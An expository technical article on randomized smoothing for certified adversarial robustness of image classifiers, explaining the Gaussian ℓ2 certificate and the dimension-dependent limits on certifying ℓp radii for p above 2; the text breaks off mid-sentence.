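# Dimension limits on randomized smoothing for large-p norms: certified radius against accuracy

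## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction, and why the norm matters

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's output provably stable against small changes to its input. It runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. The frequency of that label is used to compute a distance within which no change to the input alters the answer. For Euclidean distance, the method works even on full-size photographs. For several other measures of distance, papers from 2020 reported a barrier that gets worse as images get larger. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) makes the strongest claim, that if a certificate relies only on the probabilities of the labels under noise, smoothing cannot achieve nontrivial certified accuracy against perturbations with ℓp norm of order min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)), where d is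 the number of input coordinates. For p above 2, that quantity goes to zero as d grows.

The perturbations in question are adversarial ones. An attacker can usually fool a trained image classifier with a change too small for a person to see, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress how cheap such changes are to find: the attacker runs much the same gradient descent that trained the model, this time on the input. Defences against one attack have tended to fall to the next. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation inside a stated set changes the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. That set is the threat model, and in most of this literature it is an ℓp ball: all perturbations v whose ℓp norm

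‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p)

stays below some radius. For p = 2 this is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest coordinates dominate the sum, and for p = ∞ the norm is just the size of the largest coordinate.

Two image sizes recur in this subject. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A 224 × 224 colour image, the usual input size for the much larger ImageNet, has d = 150,528. When pixel values are scaled to [0, 1], one intensity level of an 8-bit image is 1/255. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, call ℓ∞ the most standard threat model for adversarial examples and say that computer-vision researchers care most about changes of up to 8 or 16 intensity levels per pixel.

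### The Gaussian certificate

The central result comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input x, and let the smoothed classifier g return the label that f gives most often to these noisy copies. Write p1 for the probability of that label under the noise and p2 for the probability of the runner-up. (The p of the ℓp norm is a different thing; the clash of letters is standard.) Then g gives the same label to x + δ for every perturbation δ with Euclidean length below

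r2 = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 about 99% of the time.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy images, one centred at x and the other at x + δ, for a fixed perturbation δ. We know only that the base classifier gives the top label to a fraction p1 of images from the first distribution. We then need to find the smallest fraction of images from the second that could receive the same label.

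The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, answers that question. Consider the region containing every point z where the ratio of the shifted density to the original density is at most t, with t chosen so that the region has probability p1 under the original cloud. No other region with original probability p1 has less probability under the shifted cloud. Any competing region can be formed by dropping some points from this one and adding others of equal original probability. Each unit of original probability dropped carries at most t units of shifted probability, and each unit added carries more than t, so the exchange cannot lower the region's shifted probability.

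For two Gaussians that differ only in their centre, the ratio at z is exp(δ·z/σ² + b), where b does not depend on z. The ratio increases with the inner product δ·z and depends on z only through it. The points with the lowest ratios therefore form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. This means the worst-case base classifier for this δ is linear, even when neural networks and all other classifiers are allowed.

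The rest is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, whatever d may be. The half-space of the top label extends a distance σΦ⁻¹(p1) past x in that direction. Moving the centre of the cloud by ‖δ‖₂ towards the boundary leaves the top label with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and the mirror-image argument gives any other label at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p2) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).

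The top label remains the most probable as long as the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < r2. With two classes, p2 = 1 − p1, so the formula reduces to r2 = σΦ⁻¹(p1).

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter derivation of the same radius. If h(x) is the probability of a label under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. At the original input, the transformed probabilities of the two leading labels differ by Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2). This gap shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before r2.

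No larger radius can be certified from p1 and p2 alone. If p1 + p2 ≤ 1, then for any δ longer than r2 there is a base classifier with the same label probabilities at x whose smoothed version changes label at x + δ. This classifier assigns the top label to the half-space above and the runner-up to an opposite half-space of probability p2. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the set of perturbations provably harmless under Gaussian noise, given only p1 and p2, is exactly a Euclidean ball. Two earlier guarantees for the same noise, by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, gave smaller radii.

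The proof assumes nothing about f. This is the method's main attraction, since nobody knows which regularity conditions a large network satisfies. It also causes the trouble with dimension, because the certificate has to hold for the worst classifier consistent with two numbers.

### From Euclidean radius to larger p

The formula for r2 does not contain the dimension d, but dimension enters when the attacker's budget is an ℓp norm with p above 2. Cohen and colleagues note that with a Euclidean budget of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8 levels can change every coordinate by up to 8, so the Euclidean length of the largest possible change grows with the square root of the number of coordinates.

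Hölder's inequality makes this exact. Write the sum of squares as a sum of products vᵢ² · 1 and apply the inequality with exponents p/2 and p/(p − 2):

‖v‖₂² = Σ vᵢ² · 1 ≤ (Σ |vᵢ|^p)^(2/p) · d^(1 − 2/p).

Taking square roots gives ‖v‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) ‖v‖ₚ. Any perturbation with ‖v‖ₚ below

rp = r2 · d^(1/p − 1/2)

therefore has Euclidean length below r2, and the Gaussian certificate covers it. This is the form in which Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, state the Gaussian radius for p ≥ 2. For p = ∞ the recipe is to divide the Euclidean radius by √d. For p below 2 there is no such penalty, because the ℓp ball of a given radius already lies inside the Euclidean ball of the same radius.

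With Gaussian noise, no argument from p1 and p2 alone can certify a larger ℓp radius than this conversion gives. Hölder's inequality holds with equality when all coordinates of v have the same absolute value, so the ℓp ball of radius rp touches the boundary of the Euclidean ball at those points. Any larger ℓp ball contains perturbations outside the Euclidean ball, and for each of them there is a half-space classifier with the same p1 and p2 whose smoothed version changes its label. For the perturbation that adds the same amount ε to every coordinate, that classifier compares the sum of all pixel values with a threshold. This perturbation has Euclidean length ε√d, while the noise along its direction has standard deviation σ regardless of d.

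In numbers, take σ = 0.5, so that the noise has a standard deviation of half the full pixel range, and suppose the base classifier still gives the top label to 99% of the noisy copies. In the two-class case:

| | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| certified ℓ2 radius | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| certified ℓ4 radius | 0.156 | 0.059 |
| certified ℓ∞ radius | 0.021 (about 5.3/255) | 0.0030 (about 0.76/255) |
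| σ needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at p1 = 0.99 | 0.75 | 5.2 |

On the small image, the ℓ∞ guarantee covers a change of five intensity levels, which is less than 8/255 but of the same order of magnitude. On the large image, it covers less than one level, so it doesn't cover any change that an 8-bit file can store. The ℓ4 row shows a milder decline because the penalty is the fourth root of d, about 7.4 for the small image and 19.7 for the large one, compared with 55 and 388 for ℓ∞.

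The last row gives the noise level needed to reach a radius of 8/255. At σ = 5.2, the standard deviation of the noise is more than five times the full range from black to white. Keeping σ at 0.5 and using a more reliable base classifier is feasible for the small image, where p1 would have to reach about 0.99975. For the large image, the base classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10^130.

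### The ceiling set by sampling

No one can compute p1 exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label, then n fresh copies to obtain a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. They set the upper bound on p2 to one minus this lower bound. If the bound on p1 does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. The guarantee holds except with probability α over the draw of the noise. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives the standard settings as n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

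Sampling puts a hard cap on the radius. Suppose the base classifier returns the same label everywhere, so that the true p1 is 1 and the formula would allow an infinite radius. All n samples agree. But a label with true probability q also wins all n draws with probability q^n, so the data cannot exclude any q above α^(1/n). The largest radius that the procedure can report is

σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

At the standard settings, α^(1/n) is about 0.99993 and the cap is about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ, though by their formula 4σ requires about 218,000 samples. The cap rises very slowly with the number of samples, and reaching 5σ requires about 24 million. They report 110 seconds for 100,000 samples on an ImageNet picture, so 24 million would take over seven hours for one image.

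The cap explains why, in nearly every published plot of certified accuracy against radius, the curve declines gently and then drops straight to zero. Voráček softens the drop with a randomized version of the confidence interval, which he proves optimal for this estimation problem. The gain at the end of the curve is small. When all 100,000 samples agree, a typical draw of the extra randomness raises the cap from about 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

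Converted to ℓ∞, the cap at σ = 0.5 is about 8.8/255 for the small image and 1.25/255 for the large one. Certifying a radius of 8/255 on the large image therefore requires σ of at least 3.2, even when every noisy copy gets the same label. The cap arises because the label probabilities are estimated from samples. Exact probabilities would remove it but would leave the factor d^(1/p − 1/2).

### Certified radius, true radius and the best any classifier could do

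Statements about the limits of smoothing often slide between three quantities.

The impossibility theorems bound the radius provable from label probabilities. Kumar and colleagues define it as the largest ℓp radius that holds for all classifiers with given values of p1 and p2 under a given noise distribution. It is a worst case over base classifiers, so the network in use affects it only through p1 and p2.

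The true radius of a particular smoothed classifier at a given input is the distance to the nearest point where that classifier's label changes. Cullen and colleagues define it as the quantity that every certificate tries to bound from below. The certified radius can be much smaller than the true radius, as an extreme case from Cohen and colleagues shows. The base classifier returns −1 on an interval from −t to t on the real line and +1 everywhere else, and the noise has σ = 1. For t ≈ 0.613, the label +1 has probability 0.54 at the origin, so the certified radius there is 0.1. But the probability of −1 is highest when the Gaussian is centred at the origin and falls as it moves in either direction, so the smoothed classifier returns +1 everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

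Linear classifiers show how the choice of norm widens the gap. For two classes and a linear base classifier with weight vector w and offset b, smoothing changes no prediction, and the Gaussian certificate equals the Euclidean distance to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. The true ℓ∞ radius of the same classifier is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. If all weights are equal, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂, and the converted certificate is also exact. If the classifier instead depends on only one coordinate, with its threshold 0.3 away from the current value, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of w are equal and the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.3, or 76/255. On a CIFAR-sized image, the converted certificate is only 0.3/√3072, or 1.4/255. It loses the whole factor √d because p1 and p2 are the same for both classifiers, so the certificate must hold for both.

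A limit on the robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on a task would be a fact about the data, and it would apply to every defence. Kumar and colleagues mention in passing that adversarial examples might be unavoidable for certain types of problems, citing work by Shafahi and colleagues. A limit on label-probability certificates is much weaker. For example, a toy task might be to tell dark images, with every pixel at 0.25, from bright ones, with every pixel at 0.75. A classifier that compares the mean brightness with 0.5 withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.25 in any dimension. Smoothing it with σ = 0.5 and the standard number of samples certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.25/255 on a 224 × 224 image.

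With exact probabilities, the Gaussian certificate would recover the full 0.25 on this task, because p1 approaches 1 as d grows. The decline with dimension applies when p1 and p2 are fixed.

A certified radius is always a lower bound on the true radius, and the certified accuracy of one smoothed classifier is a lower bound on what the task permits. An upper limit on the certificate therefore limits neither the true radius nor what the task permits. A certificate also does not show that the label is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 for every input, which is certified at every input but has low accuracy.

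### What exactly trades off against what

After the Euclidean result, the obvious next step was to change the noise. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions and certifies a Euclidean ball, so noise of a different shape might certify an ℓ∞ ball whose radius doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. Cohen and colleagues wrote that other distributions might give similarly natural guarantees for general ℓp balls, and Blum and colleagues took this up as an open problem. By then, suitable noise had been found for some cases with p below 2, with Laplace noise for ℓ1 and a discrete distribution for ℓ0, which counts the number of changed coordinates. The case p > 2 remained open until 2020, when three groups proved impossibility theorems.

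What those theorems exclude is easy to misstate. In the two-class case the Gaussian radius is a product of three factors:

rp = σ · d^(1/p − 1/2) · Φ⁻¹(p1).

So Gaussian noise attains the order d^(1/p − 1/2) at a fixed noise level and fixed label probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that smoothing that meets a weak accuracy condition certifies a radius of at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2), and they note that Gaussian noise matches this bound up to constants. For ℓ∞, the bound rules out a radius that stays constant as images grow, or that shrinks only like d^(−1/4). They summarise the result as saying that no smoothing technique using only label probabilities can certify nontrivial accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius Ω(d^(−1/2)), that is, at least some constant times 1/√d. Read literally, this summary would also rule out the Gaussian certificate of the previous pages, which has exactly that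 order. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that Gaussian noise already has the best dependence on d within the families of noise they study, and Blum and colleagues call dividing the Gaussian radius by √d almost optimal for ℓ∞.

The certified radius in the Gaussian formula is proportional to the noise level σ, so letting σ grow like d^(1/2 − 1/p), or √d for ℓ∞, keeps the radius constant in every dimension as long as p1 and p2 hold steady. This does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because such noise fails the theorem's accuracy condition, which requires that for any two inputs at ℓp distance 1 or more, some base classifier has clearly different label probabilities at the two. Once σ is large, two images that differ by 1 in a single coordinate no longer meet this condition. The classifier may still be accurate on a given task, because the classes may differ in many coordinates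 at once. But the noise may also leave the base classifier unable to recognise the image, so that p1 falls towards p2 or the most probable label is wrong. Yang and colleagues describe the limiting case, a Gaussian so wide that the smoothed classifier is roughly constant, and therefore perfectly robust but useless. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed images classified correctly, fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.00. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at p1 = 0.99 would require σ = 5.2.

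Showing that the noise must be large does not by itself show that the classifier must be poor. Blum and colleagues argue informally that it will be, because pixel values are confined to a fixed range and the required noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information. However, in the paper that started the discussion, Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images tolerate more noise, and they prove a version of this for images at two resolutions. If the base classifier first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, the averaging halves the noise, so the larger image can carry twice the σ with the same label probabilities and twice the Euclidean radius. The ℓ∞ radius is the Euclidean radius divided by √d, which also doubles because the larger image has four times as many coordinates, so the ℓ∞ radius is the same at both resolutions.

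## The limit for independent and symmetric noise

The most direct way to look for better noise is to go on drawing it separately for each pixel and change only its shape. (A pixel here means one of the d input coordinates, so a colour image has three at each position.) Kumar and colleagues prove that this cannot remove the factor d^(1/p − 1/2). Suppose the noise in different pixels is independent and follows a single distribution, symmetric about zero, with standard deviation σ. Then the largest ℓp radius that p1 and p2 can certify satisfies

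rp ≤ σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

The certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the given p1 and p2, so a single counterexample is enough to prove an upper limit on the certified radius.

### A classifier that adds up the pixels

The sum S of the noise over all d pixels is symmetric about zero, and its variance is dσ² because the noise is independent across pixels. The thresholds s1 and s2 are defined so that S ≤ s1 with probability p1 and S ≥ s2 with probability p2.

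The bad classifier sums the pixel values of the image it receives and subtracts the sum for the clean image x. If the difference is at most s1, it returns the top label. If the difference is at least s2, it returns the runner-up, and in between it returns other labels. With two classes, s1 and s2 are equal, so there are no other labels to return. By construction, the classifier's label probabilities at x are exactly p1 and p2.

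Now let the attacker add the same small amount ε to every pixel, which raises the sum by dε. The top label now has probability P(S ≤ s1 − dε), and the runner-up has probability P(S ≥ s2 − dε). By symmetry, the latter equals P(S ≤ dε − s2). Both are probabilities that S lies below some value, so the runner-up wins once its value is the larger one, that is, once

ε > (s1 + s2)/(2d).

It remains to show that the thresholds cannot be large. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity lies far from its mean, using only the variance: P(|S| ≥ s) ≤ dσ²/s². Half of that probability belongs to each side, so P(S ≥ s) ≤ dσ²/(2s²). At s = s1 the left side is 1 − p1, and at s = s2 it is p2. Solving for the thresholds gives

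s1 ≤ σ√d / √(2(1 − p1)) and s2 ≤ σ√d / √(2p2).

A perturbation that adds ε to each of d pixels has ℓp norm ε·d^(1/p). Putting the pieces together gives the theorem.

The limit depends on the dimension d because the attacker can change every coordinate by ε in the same direction, for a total of dε, while the independent noise partly cancels, so its sum has a spread of only σ√d. Averaging many noisy measurements reduces error for the same reason.

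At p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01, the bound is 7.07σ times the dimension factor, and the Gaussian certificate is 2.33σ times the same factor. For σ = 0.5 and p = ∞, the bound is 16.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 2.3/255 on a 224 × 224 image, while Gaussian noise certifies 5.3/255 and 0.76/255. The theorem therefore rules out certifying 8/255 on the larger image with any noise of this kind at these values of σ and p1, but it doesn't settle whether this is possible on the CIFAR-10 image.

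The bound loosens quickly as p1 approaches 1. At the highest p1 one can establish with 100,000 samples, about 0.99993, the bound is 85σ, compared with 3.8σ for the Gaussian certificate. With σ = 0.5 on the large image, 85σ corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 28/255, so for a very reliable base classifier, Chebyshev's inequality alone rules out few radii of practical interest.

### How much each premise matters

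Most of that looseness disappears if the shape of the noise stays the same as images grow. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent terms with a common distribution is close to normal, so s1 approaches σ√d·Φ⁻¹(p1) and s2 approaches −σ√d·Φ⁻¹(p2). The bad classifier is then a counterexample to any certificate larger than the Gaussian one. The convergence is practically complete at d = 3,072. With Laplace noise, whose tails are much heavier than Gaussian tails, the limit at p1 = 0.99 exceeds the Gaussian 2.3263σ by only about 0.0002σ. So for given σ, p1 and p2, changing the shape of the noise can barely increase the certified radius, even on a small image.

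The remaining case is noise whose shape changes with d. For the sum to come near Chebyshev's limit at p1 = 0.99, it must be almost exactly zero about 98% of the time and very large otherwise. Independent noise behaves this way only if it nearly always leaves nearly all pixels unchanged and, on rare occasions, changes one by a very large amount. About 98% of the noisy copies are then practically identical to the original image. If a base classifier assigns the runner-up label only to points very close to x + δ, a tiny δ changes the smoothed label. The gap between 2.33σ and 7.07σ is probably just slack in the proof.

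The argument uses independence only to determine the variance of S, so noise that is uncorrelated across pixels gives the same bound, provided S is still symmetric. The noise must also have continuous support, meaning that it can take any value in an unbroken range. This ensures that thresholds with exactly the probabilities p1 and p2 exist and that the runner-up overtakes the top label without a tie.

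The proof's finite-variance assumption seems more restrictive, but a different classifier gives the same 1/√d factor for Cauchy noise, whose variance is infinite. The pixel-summing classifier no longer gives that factor because the sum of d independent Cauchy variables spreads in proportion to d, as fast as the attacker's dε. For Cauchy noise of scale γ, its limit at p1 = 0.99 is about 31.8γ in any dimension. The different classifier counts how many pixels lie above their clean values. Under the noise, this count has mean d/2 and standard deviation √d/2, and adding ε to every pixel raises it by about dε/(πγ). At the same p1, the label flips when ε exceeds about 3.65γ/√d.

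The limit depends mainly on the remaining premise, that the certificate must hold for every base classifier. Nobody would deploy a network that only adds up pixels, but the certificate has to cover it because knowing p1 and p2 isn't enough to rule it out.

### Particular shapes of noise

Kumar and colleagues tighten the bound for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density in each pixel is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q). The exponent q sets the shape: q = 1 gives Laplace noise, q = 2 Gaussian noise, and as q grows the distribution approaches a uniform one on the interval from −b to b. The bad classifier stays the same, but a Chernoff bound takes the place of Chebyshev's inequality. A Chernoff bound uses the average of e^(tS) for a well-chosen t, so it exploits the fast decay of the tails:

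P(S ≥ s) ≤ e^(−ts) · (E e^(tz))^d,

where z is the noise in one pixel. For q ≥ 2 the average E e^(tz) is at most e^(t²σ²/2), its value for Gaussian noise with the same variance. Setting t = s/(dσ²) gives P(S ≥ s) ≤ exp(−s²/(2dσ²)), and the rest of the proof goes through as before:

rp ≤ (σ/√2) · d^(1/p − 1/2) · (√ln(1/(1 − p1)) + √ln(1/p2)).

This bound is the dimension factor times 3.03σ at p1 = 0.99 and 4.4σ at p1 = 0.99993, where Chebyshev's inequality gives 85σ. For q between 1 and 2, the same method gives a bound that is looser by a factor of √2, provided that 1 − p1 and p2 are not exponentially small in d. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing is optimal within this family for p ≥ 2, up to a constant factor.

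Their CIFAR-10 experiments compare noise of different shapes, and they present the results as support for the theory. Given σ, p1 and p2, the attainable radius hardly depends on the shape when d is 3,072. A new shape could still help if networks recognised images better under it than under Gaussian noise of the same σ, because p1 would then be higher. A bound at fixed p1 cannot show whether this happens, but such experiments on trained networks can measure it.

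For noise with a sharp edge, the limits come from a different argument. Take noise uniform on the cube that allows each pixel a change between −b and b, and again add ε to every pixel. In each coordinate the old and new ranges overlap in a share 1 − ε/(2b) of their length, so the two cubes share a fraction (1 − ε/(2b))^d of their volume. Once this fraction drops below one half, most noisy copies of the attacked image fall where no noisy copy of the original could fall. The base classifier can return the runner-up label there without any effect on p1 or p2. That happens no later than ε = 2b·ln 2/d, or about 1.39b/d, and so

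rp ≤ 1.39 b · d^(1/p − 1).

This limit has the order that Kumar and colleagues report for the cube, and it is far worse than the Gaussian limit. With σ = 0.5, the cube has b = 0.87, and the ℓ∞ limit on a CIFAR-10 image is a tenth of one intensity level, even for a base classifier that never errs under the noise. The central limit theorem still gives a valid upper bound for this noise, but the bound is very loose because an attacker gains far more from the edge than from the sum.

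For noise uniform on an ℓ1 ball of radius b (all noise vectors whose absolute values add up to at most b), changing one pixel is enough to derive the limit. If the ball shifts by ε along one coordinate, the old and new balls intersect in another ℓ1 ball, centred halfway between them, with radius b − ε/2. The intersection holds the same fraction (1 − ε/(2b))^d of the volume, so the critical ε is again at most 1.39b/d. A change to a single pixel has the same size in every ℓp norm, so the limit does not depend on p. Kumar and colleagues state it as 2b/d.

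They say the bounds for the cube and the ℓ1 ball have an even worse dependence on d than the general theorem's. This is right for the cube, but for the ℓ1 ball it depends on what one holds fixed as d grows.

### Noise per pixel and total noise

The same ambiguity affects a result about Euclidean distance, which seems to contradict the claim that the Gaussian ℓ2 certificate does not depend on dimension. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture* (2021), consider any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin, so that z and −z are equally likely. The pixels need not be independent. They prove that the certified ℓ2 radius is below

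(5/√d) · R,

where R is the radius of a ball around the origin that holds a share p1/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷) of the noise. They summarise this as a radius that scales as O(1/√d).

The argument again uses a bad classifier, this time based on a ball with a slice cut off. In high dimension, a vector z has only a small component, typically about ‖z‖₂/√d, in a randomly chosen direction. The component exceeds five times that size for fewer than 5 directions in 10 million. So there is some direction u in which at most this fraction of the noise inside the ball reaches further than 5R/√d. The base classifier returns the top label only on the part of the ball within that distance along u, which still has probability at least p1. If the image moves by 5R/√d in the direction u, a noisy copy can get the top label only if its noise has no positive component along u. By symmetry that happens at most half the time,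 so the certificate cannot extend this far.

For Gaussian noise, the squared length of the noise vector is a sum of d independent terms that average σ², so the length is close to σ√d and fluctuates by only about 0.7σ in any dimension. The ball that holds 99% of the noise therefore has a radius R of about σ(√d + 1.6). With this R, the bound is 5.15σ for d = 3,072 and 5.02σ for d = 150,528. The bound approaches 5σ as d grows, because the √d in R cancels the √d in the denominator. This limit is about twice the Gaussian certificate of 2.33σ.

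So at a fixed σ, the theorem allows an ℓ2 radius that does not shrink as d increases, and Gaussian noise certifies one. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also finds an ℓ2 radius independent of dimension for the standard certificate, under a concentration condition. Noise close in shape to the Gaussian behaves similarly. For the exponential standard Gaussian family, *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives a radius that converges to the ordinary Gaussian formula as d increases.

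The decline at rate 1/√d appears if R, the total size of the noise vector, stays fixed. The noise in each pixel, σ, then shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Wu and colleagues' poster plots this case, with σ = 1/√d and p1 = 0.999. On a 224 × 224 image, that is a standard deviation of 0.0026, or two thirds of one intensity level. The certified radius falls along this curve mainly because the noise does. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), whose method starts from this bound, uses the same setting in its own plot and describes the ℓ2 limit of ordinary smoothing as falling at rate 1/√d.

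For images, it usually makes more sense to hold the noise per pixel fixed, because pixel values range from 0 to 1 at every resolution. Cohen and colleagues used σ between 0.25 and 1 in their ImageNet experiments, hundreds of times the level in the plot.

The ℓ1-ball bound of 2b/d also has to be restated in terms of σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. The absolute noise in one pixel exceeds t with probability (1 − t/b)^d, so the variance per pixel is 2b²/((d + 1)(d + 2)). This makes σ about √2·b/d and the bound about √2·σ. For σ = 0.5, b has to be about 1,087 for a CIFAR-10 image and 53,000 for the large image, and the bound is 0.71 in both cases.

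For the Euclidean norm, the limits compare as follows.

| Noise | Limit on the ℓ2 radius as stated | Noise per pixel (σ) | The limit in terms of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exact certificate at p1 = 0.99 | 2.33σ | σ | 2.33σ |
| Gaussian, bound of Wu and colleagues | 5R/√d | about R/√d | about 5σ |
| uniform on an ℓ1 ball of radius b | 2b/d | about 1.41b/d | about 1.41σ |
| uniform on a cube from −b to b | 1.39b/√d | 0.58b | 2.40σ/√d |

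Only the cube has an ℓ2 limit that shrinks at fixed noise per pixel.

For p above 2, the decline remains whichever measure is used. The pixels of the ℓ1-ball noise are uncorrelated, so the pixel-summing classifier applies and the factor d^(1/p − 1/2) returns, despite the seemingly generous ℓ1-ball bound of about 1.41σ for the ℓ∞ norm. Wu and colleagues extend their bound to ℓp norms when the noise is spherically symmetric, that is, when all directions are equally likely. They obtain 5R/d^(1 − 1/p), which for Gaussian noise is about 5σ·d^(1/p − 1/2), the same order as in the theorem for independent noise. They give a second bound, computed from the data for individual inputs, and report that on real data the gap between certified radii and their upper bounds is small.

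### The radius as p grows

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, reaches a negative result by letting p grow, where the other theorems let d grow. He matches the noise to the norm, with generalized Gaussian noise of exponent q = p, and derives a certificate from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Running a classifier on two noisy images cannot increase the divergence between them. If the top label changes, the two distributions over labels must differ by at least

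L = −log(2√(p1p2) + 1 − p1 − p2).

If the divergence between the noise around x and the noise around x + δ is below L, the label cannot change.

For p = 1 and p = 2, that divergence is simply (‖δ‖ₚ/b)^p, with b the scale parameter of the noise, and the certified radius is b·L^(1/p). For Gaussian noise at p1 = 0.99 this comes to 1.80σ, below the exact 2.33σ. For larger p, the divergence also contains lower powers of the perturbation. With p = 4 it is

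‖δ‖₄⁴/b⁴ + 2.03·‖δ‖₂²/b².

To turn this into a pure ℓ4 guarantee, Hayes bounds the ℓ2 norm by d^(1/4) times the ℓ4 norm. In high dimension the ℓ2 term then dominates, and the certified radius is about 1.53σ/d^(1/4). The radius again scales as d^(1/p − 1/2), with a smaller constant than for Gaussian noise.

He derives his limit for large p differently, by requiring one common radius ε for the ℓ2, ℓ4, … and ℓp norms, which removes d from the inequality. As p increases, at least one of the coefficients of the powers of ε/b grows without bound, while L stays the same. So ε must go to zero, or the noise must become arbitrarily large, and he expects such noise to prevent any classifier from achieving a low error.

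This limit applies to one certificate with one family of noise. As p grows, the matched noise approaches the uniform distribution on a cube. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between uniform distributions on two shifted cubes is infinite, because each puts mass where the other has none. The volume of the overlap still certifies a positive radius for the cube in any finite dimension. With Gaussian noise, the certified ℓp radius falls as p grows, but for a fixed d it levels off at r2/√d.

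The common radius also affects how to read Hayes's experiments. On 400 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, he reports non-negligible certified radii for the ℓ3, ℓ4 and ℓ5 norms. For ℓ4, he sets the ℓ2 radius equal to the ℓ4 radius, and the guarantee covers perturbations that satisfy both limits. Since the ℓ4 norm never exceeds the ℓ2 norm, those perturbations form an ℓ2 ball. For ℓ3 and ℓ5, the same step gives an ℓ1 ball. A perturbation that changes every pixel slightly can be within the stated ℓ4 radius but far outside the certified set.

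## The limit for any fixed noise distribution

The pixel-summing classifier relies on independent noise partly cancelling in the sum, but correlated noise need not cancel. For example, if each noisy copy brightens or darkens every pixel by the same random amount, an attacker who brightens every pixel slightly gains very little. Blum and colleagues prove that such correlations can't remove the dependence on dimension. Their theorem covers every noise distribution, however the pixels depend on one another, as long as every input receives noise from the same distribution. They fix the radius and ask how much noise is needed to certify it, rather than asking what radius a given noise can certify.

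### From a guarantee to a condition on the noise

Let ε be the desired ℓp radius and δ a threshold for the score gap p1 − p2. The guarantee must ensure that, for any base classifier, no perturbation v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε changes the smoothed classifier's label at an input where its score gap is above δ. With two classes the gap is 2p1 − 1, so δ = 0.98 corresponds to p1 = 0.99.

Blum and colleagues first show that, under the guarantee, shifting the noise distribution D by any v in the ball gives a distribution D + v whose total variation distance from D is at most δ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

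Suppose the distance exceeded δ for some v. Then some set S would have a probability under D that exceeds its probability s under D + v by more than δ. Place the clean image at the origin and define a randomized base classifier with two labels. Inside S it returns label 1 with probability 1 − s/2, and outside S with probability 1/2 − s/2. If the noisy copies fall in S with probability P, label 1 then has probability

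1/2 + (P − s)/2.

At the clean image, P − s is more than δ, so label 1 leads by more than δ. At the attacked image, P equals s, so the two labels tie. The tie-breaking rule can then pick the other label, so the guarantee fails.

If no single point has positive probability under the noise, then by Lyapunov's convexity theorem a deterministic classifier can replace this randomized one and have the same label probabilities at both images.

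The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Moving the noise by v changes the probability of any label by at most the total variation distance between the original and shifted noise, so the top label can't change if the score gap δ is more than twice that distance. If δ is between one and two times the distance, whether the top label can change depends on the noise distribution. For Gaussian noise and two classes, requiring the distance to be at most δ allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2σΦ⁻¹(p1), twice the certified radius.

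### Noise along one direction

The core of the proof is a statement about noise on a line. If moving the noise η by ε changes its distribution by at most δ in total variation, then

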